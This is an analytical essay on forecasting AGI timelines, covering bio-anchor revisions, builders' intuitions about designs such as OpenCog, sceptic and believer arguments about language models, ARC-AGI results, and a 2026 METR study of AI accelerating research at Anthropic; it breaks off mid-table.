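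The upper limit on the date holds only if brute force would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, while Karnofsky wrote in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he thought something not too different from GPT would probably suffice. So they disagreed more about a design than about brains. The upper limit also cannot support Karnofsky's ceiling of 50% by 2036, because a cheaper route could arrive before the expensive one becomes affordable. He based that ceiling on a general sense that too many uncertain things would have to go right in 15 years.

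### How later data changed the answer

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. By early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the change to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, but later data put the rate at about 200%. She was nearly right about how quickly computing would get cheaper and companies would spend more on it.

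Her main source for that number was a study of image-labeling programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress would be faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on general intelligence. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Alexander explains that researchers later found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. In the rough sum above, the study's unadjusted rate would have moved the date only from 2048 to 2042. With the growth Alexander reports, in which computation increases 3.6-fold and efficiency triples each year, the date becomes 2031. John Crox's more careful recalculation, which Alexander cites, used Davidson's 2023 extension of the model and gave 2030.

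The anchors caused most of the argument but turned out to make little difference. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Faster growth also reduces the effect of any remaining error. If Cotra's estimate of the computation needed was too low by a factor of a thousand, the predicted date moves almost eight years later at the growth rate she assumed, but three years later at the rate that occurred.

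Alexander concludes that the method was sound and one input was badly wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, arguing that estimating how much computation AGI needs was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle that yet, because the amount will remain unknown until someone builds AGI. Alexander was impressed that the corrected date of about 2030 matched what other forecasters believed in early 2026, but the match is weak evidence because many of them watch the same trends in computing. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander sees none so far, although he counts letting models reason at length before answering as a smaller break in the trend. Yudkowsky was closer on the date. He had argued that AGI would come before 2050, because either current methods would succeed early or researchers would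 find better ones while they waited.

Even the claim that Cotra's original forecast failed depends on what she was forecasting. Alexander treats it as a forecast of AGI, but Cotra was forecasting AI that could make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 but thinks putting it to use will be slow and difficult could still accept her date of 2050.

### Failed predictions, electricity and growth

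People arguing about AGI more often compare it with something familiar than calculate a prior. Sceptics point to decades of failed predictions of human-level AI. These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident of an early date, but they are evidence about forecasts rather than technologies, and do little to show when AGI will arrive. A technology that is about to arrive can have as long a record of failed predictions as one that never will. Yudkowsky notes that two years before the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon, people were still saying that each was fifty years off.

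Others compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology (one that changes work in most industries). Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so this comparison suggests that AI will also take decades to transform the economy. It helps predict what happens after an invention but provides almost no evidence about when the invention will come. The comparison should therefore get a lot of weight from someone who defines AGI's arrival as wide use by firms, and very little from someone who defines it as the first working system in a laboratory.

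The comparison that allows for the most dramatic change is with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, after which the economy grew many times faster. Two such events in about 10,000 years suggest a 0.2% chance of another in any given decade. But Davidson assumes that the chance depends on how much technological progress occurs rather than on how many years pass. Since most technological progress is recent, the same two events then allow a chance of up to 1 in 130 a year, or about 7% a decade. Someone who thinks the gaps between such events are shrinking could expect the next one soon. Two cases are too few to show which reading is right.

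AGI resembles all of these reference classes in some ways, and adding more would not show which resemblance affects its timing. Davidson uses several classes and weights them by relevance, but he chose the weights by intuition. To judge relevance, a forecaster needs some idea of what today's systems need to become AGI. Someone who thinks they mainly need more computing power has reason to count attempts in computing power, which gives higher probability estimates. Someone who thinks they need an idea nobody has had yet would do better to look at how long scientists usually wait for such ideas. Both forecasters use an outside view, but each chose it based on an inside view about whether current designs can succeed.

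## Whether a given design can succeed

The people building a design have the most detailed inside views about it, and some of them are very confident. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist, has worked on AGI since the early 1990s. In spring 2012 he debated Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. At the end of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel admitted that he strongly felt his design, OpenCog, could become a human-level intelligence, but could argue only that this "seems plausible". He thought his critics similarly felt sure that superhuman AGI would kill everyone, but had shown only that it plausibly might.

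On 10 May 2012 someone quoted this passage on the forum LessWrong, in a post called *Strong intutions [sic]. Weak arguments. What to do?*, and asked how people should handle such cases. OpenCog is no longer prominent, but the question still applies, because most people who now say that language models will or won't reach AGI also believe it more firmly than their arguments warrant.

### What builders know and cannot pass on

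People who work on a design for years learn things about it that they could not write down, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. According to Goertzel's 2026 essay *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a component that works in a small test, or even has a mathematical proof behind it, rarely works at full scale until someone has changed parts of the algorithm, how it represents knowledge and how it communicates with neighbouring components. Someone who has made hundreds of such repairs may have a good sense of which problems can be fixed, while a reader of the published papers sees only the repairs that worked.

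Some of this knowledge depends on the builder's own idea of intelligence. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University who had worked with Goertzel, defined intelligence as adapting to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In a two-week dialogue about safety, neither Wang nor Muehlhauser changed his mind (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012). Wang said that people without the right idea of what AGI is, and how to build it, were very unlikely to know how to make it safe. That may be true, but it means an outsider can't assess Wang's design without first accepting his theory. Wang guessed that only further research would bring consensus.

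Intuition deserves more trust where people can check it often. Several commenters under the LessWrong post compared AGI with topology, a branch of mathematics whose results often surprise beginners. Topologists test plausible ideas against a stock of strange examples, and their intuition improves over the years. AGI researchers have no finished AGI to test their ideas against, so experience improves their judgment about components much more than their judgment about whether the whole will work.

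The same years of work also give a builder reasons to stay hopeful. Suppose 95% of people who devote their careers to a design would be confident in it if it could reach AGI, and 75% would be confident even if it couldn't. Their confidence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise an outsider's estimate that the design can reach AGI from 5% to about 6%. Builders of different designs report similar confidence. Voss writes in *The Secret is Out* that his own AGI project has left the research stage and that extra staff will solve the remaining engineering problems. Goertzel, who has led a yearly AGI conference since 2006, says in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that for several years he has opened it by calling the present the most exciting time ever to work on AGI, and that this was true each time.

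A builder's reaction to setbacks might help show whether their confidence in a design comes from insight or attachment. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), a paper on OpenCog's successor, recounts that Goertzel's first programs, in the early 1990s, led to no practical applications, and that he wondered whether they were too small or the approach was wrong. He then tried to run such programs across the internet in a project called Webmind, and later concluded that the technology of the time was inadequate. A commenter under the 2012 post recalled that Goertzel's company had more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom, and that he thought it was close to success when the bubble burst. The commenter considered his optimism unrealistic.

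He could seem to be explaining away every failure, but researchers who believed in neural networks also spent decades blaming poor results on small computers, and they turned out to be right. In 1995, the two cases would have looked much the same to an outsider.

### What became of OpenCog

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel estimated that, as of January 2012, his team had implemented "maybe 50%" of the OpenCog design. Assuming the design was right, he expected the finished system to resemble a gifted but uneven child, which people would have to educate.

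OpenCog stores knowledge in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. A link can connect other links as well as nodes, so the system can record information about a statement, such as its probability. Separate components for logical reasoning, evolving small programs and directing attention all work on this shared store. Goertzel's central hypothesis, which he calls "cognitive synergy", is that when one method gets stuck, another can take over the problem in a different form.

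OpenCog proved hard to use and scale. When developers connected it to neural networks, it ran far slower than the networks. Around 2020 they began to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon, with its own programming language. In the 2023 paper they still expected human-level AGI to "defy achievement" by current language models or anything centred on them. But by summer 2026, Goertzel's group was working with OmegaClaw, an agent that combines language models with a Hyperon knowledge graph. He calls it "not yet an AGI".

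Fourteen years without success is some evidence against the original intuition, though slow software would have held back good ideas too. Strong emergence, which Goertzel allows for, is an even bigger obstacle to judging the design. Twenty mechanisms together might produce a jump in ability that no nineteen of them would. If so, disappointing results from an unfinished system are little evidence about the finished one, and a builder can always attribute them to a missing mechanism.

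Goertzel proposes adding one mechanism at a time and comparing the new system with the old under matched conditions. He expects any worthwhile mechanism to improve some scores even before the rest are in place. To separate a mechanism's own effect from its effect in combination with others, he would test all eight possible combinations of three mechanisms. This is practical for three, but twenty mechanisms have more than a million combinations, so a jump in performance that needs all twenty could still go unnoticed until the last one is added.

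He has at least written down what should impress him, and few people on either side of the argument about language models have been as specific. Improvement in the system's weakest abilities would count, as would faster learning and gains that hold up on new problems. A single impressive demonstration would not count, nor would a gain that disappears after a modest change to the test.

### The argument that language models will fall short

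In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) wrote in January that scaling up language models probably wouldn't produce AGI. He still gave 2027–28 as his best guess for its arrival, and named Hyperon and LeCun's world models among the alternative designs.

Sceptics of language models generally rely on three claims: that AGI needs some particular capacity, that a language model can't acquire it at any size companies could afford, and that modest additions won't supply it. Someone who thinks the first claim is 80% likely, and each of the others 80% likely if the earlier ones are true, should think there is a 51% chance that all three are true. The probability that language models fall short may be higher, since a sceptic could be wrong about one missing capacity and right about another.

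Sceptics disagree about which capacity is missing. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* (2025) lists long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory (remembering particular events) and causal reasoning. LeCun stresses predicting the results of actions. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they don't keep learning from experience as they work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasises reliable reasoning with abstract rules. The AI researcher François Chollet emphasises the ability to master an unfamiliar task from a few examples.

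One can object that people need these capacities for their work but machines may not. As a teenager, Goertzel was struck that a simple program could beat him at checkers, and he came to see that simple methods can do many tasks that seem to require general intelligence. Sceptics can reply that a method for checkers doesn't help with anything else, and that AGI has to manage most cognitive work, including work for which nobody has found a simple method. This reply is persuasive for continual learning, which nearly every job requires, but less so for having a body, which many jobs don't require.

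### Whether growth can supply what is missing

LeCun supports his view with some arithmetic. In lectures in 2025 he put the training text of a large language model at about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

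A small child has seen as much data as the largest models have read, and LeCun concludes from this that text alone can't teach a machine what the child knows about the physical world.

This comparison makes language models seem short of data, but counting words makes them seem inefficient at learning from it. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and a model trained on 30 trillion tokens has read more than 200,000 times as many. Both counts suggest that children learn differently from models, but the first points to richer data as the remedy and the second to a better way of learning from data. A blind child learns a great deal about the world without any of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most.

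Adding video might not be enough either. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Its chapter on robots and other AI with bodies argues that a system that only watches cannot learn how to act, because it sees what goes together but cannot test what causes what. The chapter also says that a body is sufficient for learning about causes but "not strictly necessary". A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is also testing what its actions do. Reinforcement learning gives language models a great deal of such practice, which also weakens Sutton's complaint, but he is still right that the practice mostly ends when the company releases the model.

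Marcus has long argued that neural networks become unreliable on problems that differ from their training examples. In June 2025 he drew attention to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models solved it with a few discs but failed completely with more, even when the researchers supplied the method. Critics answered that the models had to write out every move, at least 1,023 for a ten-disc tower. Few people would do that without a mistake, and a model allowed to write a program can solve the puzzle in seconds.

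In July 2025 Marcus argued that models which rely on programs as tools vindicate him. He had said that neural networks would need to manipulate explicit symbols according to rules, which is what a program does. The critics described the same tools as a minor convenience.

### Whether modest additions would be enough

Continual learning gives sceptics their strongest argument. A new employee who learns in January how a firm likes its reports still knows in June, and has become faster at writing them. The numbers inside a language model don't change as people use it. Developers can let it keep notes or search old conversations, or they can retrain it now and then on its recent work. Notes work well for facts and preferences but seem less promising for skills, since reading a page of advice on negotiating doesn't make anyone a good negotiator. However, a model that can reread ten thousand pages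 of its own experience in seconds may need skills less than people do.

The essay *Foom and Doom 1* argues that AGI will need a different kind of algorithm. A commenter who had worked on models of the brain took a middle position, arguing that language models resemble the brain's cortex but lack anything like the older structures beneath it, and that AGI would be a language model with "extra stuff stapled" to it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, similarly thought that AGI might be fewer than ten improvements away, each about as large as teaching models to reason at length. That reader would be surprised if AGI needed something other than deep learning (training neural networks with many layers).

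Patel expects a clumsy system that can barely do AI research to find the missing parts itself. If it does, the additions to current designs don't have to be elegant.

### The argument that they are enough

People who think language models will be enough to reach AGI usually argue from past progress. They argue that models have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, that this improvement will continue far enough, and that the tests used to measure it cover the abilities AGI needs.

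Predictability has a mathematical basis. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses to a formula:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and D the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Halving the part of the loss due to the network's limited size takes a network almost eight times as large, and halving the part due to limited text takes about twelve times as much text. Since the computation needed grows with both, halving both parts takes about 90 times as much computation.

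However, the formula predicts loss, which is a poor guide to abilities, and it leaves out the reinforcement learning and longer reasoning behind most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The steady rise in ability since 2019 therefore came from several methods, each taking over as another became expensive. Anyone who extrapolates that rise is assuming that developers will keep finding new methods to scale.

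Whether the rise can continue far enough depends partly on how much text is available for training. Developers have already used much of the good writing on the web, and there isn't enough left for a further twelvefold increase. Reinforcement learning can make up for this shortage mainly where a program can check the answers.

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that whether current designs can reach AGI matters less than sceptics think. He says companies have no reason to try alternatives while language models keep improving. If progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they test ideas researchers have already proposed, and then further progress from where language models left off. This assumes that one of those ideas works. His own list of landmark discoveries has a 43-year gap between multilayer networks in 1967 and modern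 deep learning in 2010, so the next discovery could take a long time. As he points out, the field is now far larger and has far more computing power. That makes another 43-year wait much less likely, but has less effect on the odds of a five- or ten-year wait.

The claim that tests measure what AGI needs is probably the weakest part of the argument. One sceptic, in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, expects scaling to end in a system that could do a thousand years' worth of familiar human work in minutes or hours, but might still get 9.9 − 9.11 wrong or be unable to think of anything new. Such a system would score very well on almost every test. Others think that generality has already arrived. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, quoted by Willison (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan contrasts language models with earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo. Developers trained both for a purpose, but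 language models unexpectedly turned out to be useful for a vast range of other things. This is a real difference, and it shows that language models are broad, but AGI also has to be as good as skilled people across that breadth.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The AAAI report is the best-known evidence of expert opinion on whether current designs can reach AGI. In its survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Journalists quickly narrowed this finding to language models, as in The Decoder's headline, but the question covered every current approach.

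The wording also makes it unclear what respondents thought should change. Someone who believed that AGI needed three small additions to language models could answer "unlikely", and so could someone who expected to wait fifty years for a new theory of intelligence. According to The Decoder, over 60% thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning built on explicit symbols and rules, as OpenCog largely is. That suggests many had large changes in mind, but nobody can measure whether a language model that calls a calculator is 5% symbolic or 50%.

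Most respondents were academics (67%) and only 19% came from companies, where nearly all the people who train the largest models work. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions about AI with bodies, so the 76% may be based on fewer than the full 475 people.

TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports the survey and quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report. He called the huge investment in scaling, without a comparable effort to understand the results, "misplaced". Someone could agree with him and still expect scaling to produce AGI, but object to the investment because nobody would understand the result.

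The answers also predate most of the evidence people now argue about, including AI's proofs of famous conjectures and its recent scores on a test that a sceptic designed to expose its limits.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet introduced that test in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. A system that has practised a million chess games may be very skilled at chess without being intelligent in this sense. Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles should not help much.

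The second version, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. The third, from 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover what the controls do and what the goal is.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | Early version of o3 | 76%, or 88% with far more computation |
| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
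| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| 3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 79% |
| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The scores for version 1 come from ARC Prize, which runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported o3's 3%. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gave the first results for the games, all of which people could solve at the time. Mowshowitz reported the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

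Anyone who said that no system built around a language model would solve these puzzles was wrong. But the scores on version 1 support the narrower claim that making language models larger wouldn't be enough. Over four years, larger and better models raised the score by five points. Then OpenAI trained a model to reason at length, and the score rose by about seventy points within months. Chollet accepted in December 2024 that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

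The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on version 3 are harder to interpret, because the same model scored almost 30 points higher with an adapted setup. If that setup gave the model general help that it would also have in ordinary use, 100% is the better measure of what people can do with it. If someone tailored the setup to these games, the score partly reflects that person's intelligence. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once they knew the format, which would make the games less unfamiliar than Chollet intended. Still, even 70.3% is far above the score of under 1% eight months earlier, and special preparation would have to be remarkably effective to explain the whole increase.

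Chollet publishes a harder test whenever AI masters the last one, but this doesn't change his standard for AGI. He never said that passing the test would amount to AGI. In December 2024 he said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each new version is another attempt to find such tasks, and the relevant evidence is how difficult they are to find and how long they stay hard for AI. Version 1 lasted about five years, while the leading models went from almost nothing to 70–79% on version 3 in eight months. If nobody can make a fourth version that is easy for people and hard for AI, Chollet will have to concede that his criterion has been met, at least for puzzles and games.

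### When a changed design is still the same design

One reader of Astral Codex Ten accepted that language models are inherently limited but thought that "current AIs are no longer LLMs". Today's systems add reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools to a language model. A sceptic can argue that companies made these additions because pure language models had failed, and a believer can answer that language models needed only small additions to succeed. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, who disagreed about how far GPT could go, could each cite the system that now proves theorems as support for their own view.

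People who disagree about whether a design can reach AGI often disagree only about what counts as that design. Suppose Hugo and Ines both give a 10% chance that a larger model trained only to predict text would reach AGI. Both raise this to 40% if developers can add reasoning training and tools, and to 80% if the model can also keep learning as people use it. Hugo says language models have a 40% chance because he counts a model that keeps learning as a new design, while Ines says 80% because she doesn't. They could discover that they agree by listing the changes they allow before giving a number.

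Alexander suggests thinking of designs as a family tree and asking how far back AGI and today's language models have a common ancestor. LeCun would put it at deep learning and look for a different branch from there, and Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander then estimates how long a discovery of each size might take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for T years will probably last about T more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that a discovery of that size arrives within the next t years is

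t / (T + t)

The chance reaches 50% when t equals T, and 25% when t is a third of T. The middle two rows of the table use Alexander's figures, and the others extend his rule to discoveries he lists without dates.

| AGI needs a discovery as large as | Years since | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length (2024) | 2 | 2027 | 2028 |
| The transformer, the network behind language models (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 |
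| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 2046 | 2085 |

Alexander concludes that even someone who agrees with LeCun should see a substantial chance of AGI within five years. He treats these dates as upper limits, since there are now many more AI researchers and AI will soon help them. But the formula gives the chance of some discovery that large, which might not be the one AGI needs. If only half of such discoveries would be enough for AGI, the 25% chance for 2029 falls to about 13%. The table is more useful for showing how much the forecast depends on the size of the missing discovery, since two people who both say "AGI needs a new paradigm" could have medians more than fifty years apart if they disagree about its size.

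OmegaClaw is hard to classify because it contains a language model, though its creators said that AGI would not come from anything centred on language models. If it reached AGI, each camp would claim the success. The useful evidence would come from Goertzel's own procedure of removing one part at a time to see which abilities disappear.

### Sceptics who cannot name a decisive test

Believers often ask sceptics what result would change their minds, and many sceptics have no good answer. One of Alexander's readers promised to concede when an AI ran the blog's comment section. Another replied that a specially trained GPT-5 could probably match Alexander's decisions about comments more than 95% of the time. The promise was half a joke, but serious proposals have had the same problem. People said that chess, then Go, then olympiad mathematics would require something like general intelligence,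 and each time a system succeeded without it.

Someone can reasonably doubt that a design will lead to AGI without being able to name a test that would settle the question. Naming one would require knowing in advance which task only an AGI could do, and nobody knows that.

A sceptic should be able to name some results that would be less likely if the sceptic were right, even if none would settle the matter. If every possible result is equally likely whether or not the sceptic is right, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and AI's failures can't support the sceptic's view any more than its successes can weaken it. The sceptic who expects a brilliant system that gets 9.9 − 9.11 wrong comes close to this, because almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit. But he also expects the system to be unable to come up with new ideas, which evidence could contradict. AI has since proved conjectures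 that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. He could answer that the proofs recombined known methods, but then he would have to say what would count as a new idea in mathematics, preferably before seeing the next proof.

People who believe language models can reach AGI should also say what would change their minds. One might say that a new design is probably necessary if developers have run out of text by the early 2030s and language models still can't do most AI research on their own. Alexander's position is harder to test, because he expects progress to continue at about the same rate whether or not language models reach AGI. No discovery about the limits of language models would refute that, but a stall of several years would if companies tried one alternative after another and none worked.

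## One report on automated AI research and the opposite conclusions drawn from it

Few people in the dispute about AGI have said in advance what would change their minds, but in November 2026 one report led many of them to change their forecasts within days. On November 5, METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. By the 10th, everyone in Kokotajlo's group expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, and Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as their biggest reason. Tadepalli at first wrote an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, but by the 22nd he had decided that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. Both sides accept that Anthropic's models have been improving faster. They disagree about the cause, and about how much has to happen between faster AI research and an AI that beats people at everything.

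### What METR could see

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR never tried those models and did not ask to.

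METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided what the public could read. The evidence Anthropic removed includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks. It removed them because it thought they could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made the report's conclusions harder to check.

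Readers have had to guess which conclusion the redacted evidence supports. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, which suggests that a reader who saw all the evidence would still be uncertain.

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. It is hard to say whether such pressures would raise or lower the estimate, because fast progress makes Anthropic's technology look good but also brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

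Anthropic reaches that threshold when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Its public risk report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included a statement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

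### How METR arrived at "about twice"

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The assumptions matter because an index of ability has no natural unit. Suppose models progress from easy tasks to hard ones in one year, and from hard tasks to very hard ones in the next. Whether they improved more in the second year depends on how far apart the index places "hard"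 and "very hard".

The measured acceleration also depends on the earlier rate used for comparison. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose 12 points a year before October 2025, when 15 would have been normal. A later rise of 23 points a year is then 1.9 times the earlier rate but only 1.5 times the normal one. METR found a smaller acceleration, 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. It says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

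The unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change because the newer ones continued the steeper climb. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. With only the released models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise carried on as before. According to Mowshowitz, including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

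Most of the team settled on a rate of about two, though METR would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on those tracks progress on other work.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That figure is a subjective guess, and METR's reasons for it are redacted. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest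 factor.

Cotra worked out how much AI would have to help researchers in order to double overall progress. AI improves through better software and through more training compute. If software normally supplies two-thirds of progress, it has to improve two and a half times as fast to double the total:

1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2

If software supplies half, it has to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

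software progress = √(research labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times as much. On this account, each researcher at Anthropic now does about ten days' work each day.

In informal Slack polls, staff had similarly reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds the match striking, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. The developers in its 2025 trial had been wrong about whether AI sped them up at all. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The same month, in a review of Anthropic's February risk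 report, METR (2026) objected that the company's survey of its own staff gave little information about overall risk, partly because such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

Tadepalli tests the polls by asking what researchers would give up to keep their AI. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who also helped Cotra with her modelling:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

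If AI makes each researcher seven times faster, software progress is 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55). Losing 91% of experimental compute would cancel that gain. Losing 98% of the researchers would also cancel it, if research labour grows only with the square root of their number. Anthropic should therefore prefer either loss to giving up its AI models, and Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

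OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. They estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's formula, both answers correspond to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the real effect to be somewhat larger. The question also leaves out any help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2, and people may be no better at imagining such trades than at estimating their own speed.

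His main alternative explanation is faster growth in experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments, so Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic did. If experimental compute grew to twice its trend level, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The table uses Greenblatt's formula to show how much extra labour it would take for software to improve 2.5 times as fast. It does not account for easy ideas running out.

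| Experimental compute | Labour needed | Labour's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3 times | 100% |
| Twice the trend | 3.0 times | 66% |
| Three times the trend | 2.2 times | 46% |

In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI's share falls below half when he accounts for this growth in compute. He infers the growth from Anthropic's incentives and has not seen the figures. They may become public, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate their computing power, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A series of such reports could show whether experiments grew faster than before.

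The figures would not settle how to divide the credit between AI's labour and additional computing power. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments, and METR's 80% could be right in that sense. Forecasters still have reason to separate the two. A company has to buy more chips each time it wants more experiments, while people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI could keep speeding up research on the chips the company already has.

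Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind. He and others had stopped counting it among the leading developers, but it has since caught up on public tests. If strong internal models were now decisive, the companies with the best ones should have pulled further ahead. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on models it has not released.

### The steps from faster research to superintelligence

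Even if AI is doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, three more things have to happen for this to produce superintelligence soon. AI has to take over the research completely, progress then has to accelerate without much new hardware, and the gains have to extend from AI research to all other cognitive work. Suppose Jun and Karim both estimate how likely each step is, given the ones before it.

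| Step | Jun | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| AI is greatly speeding up AI research now | 95% | 80% |
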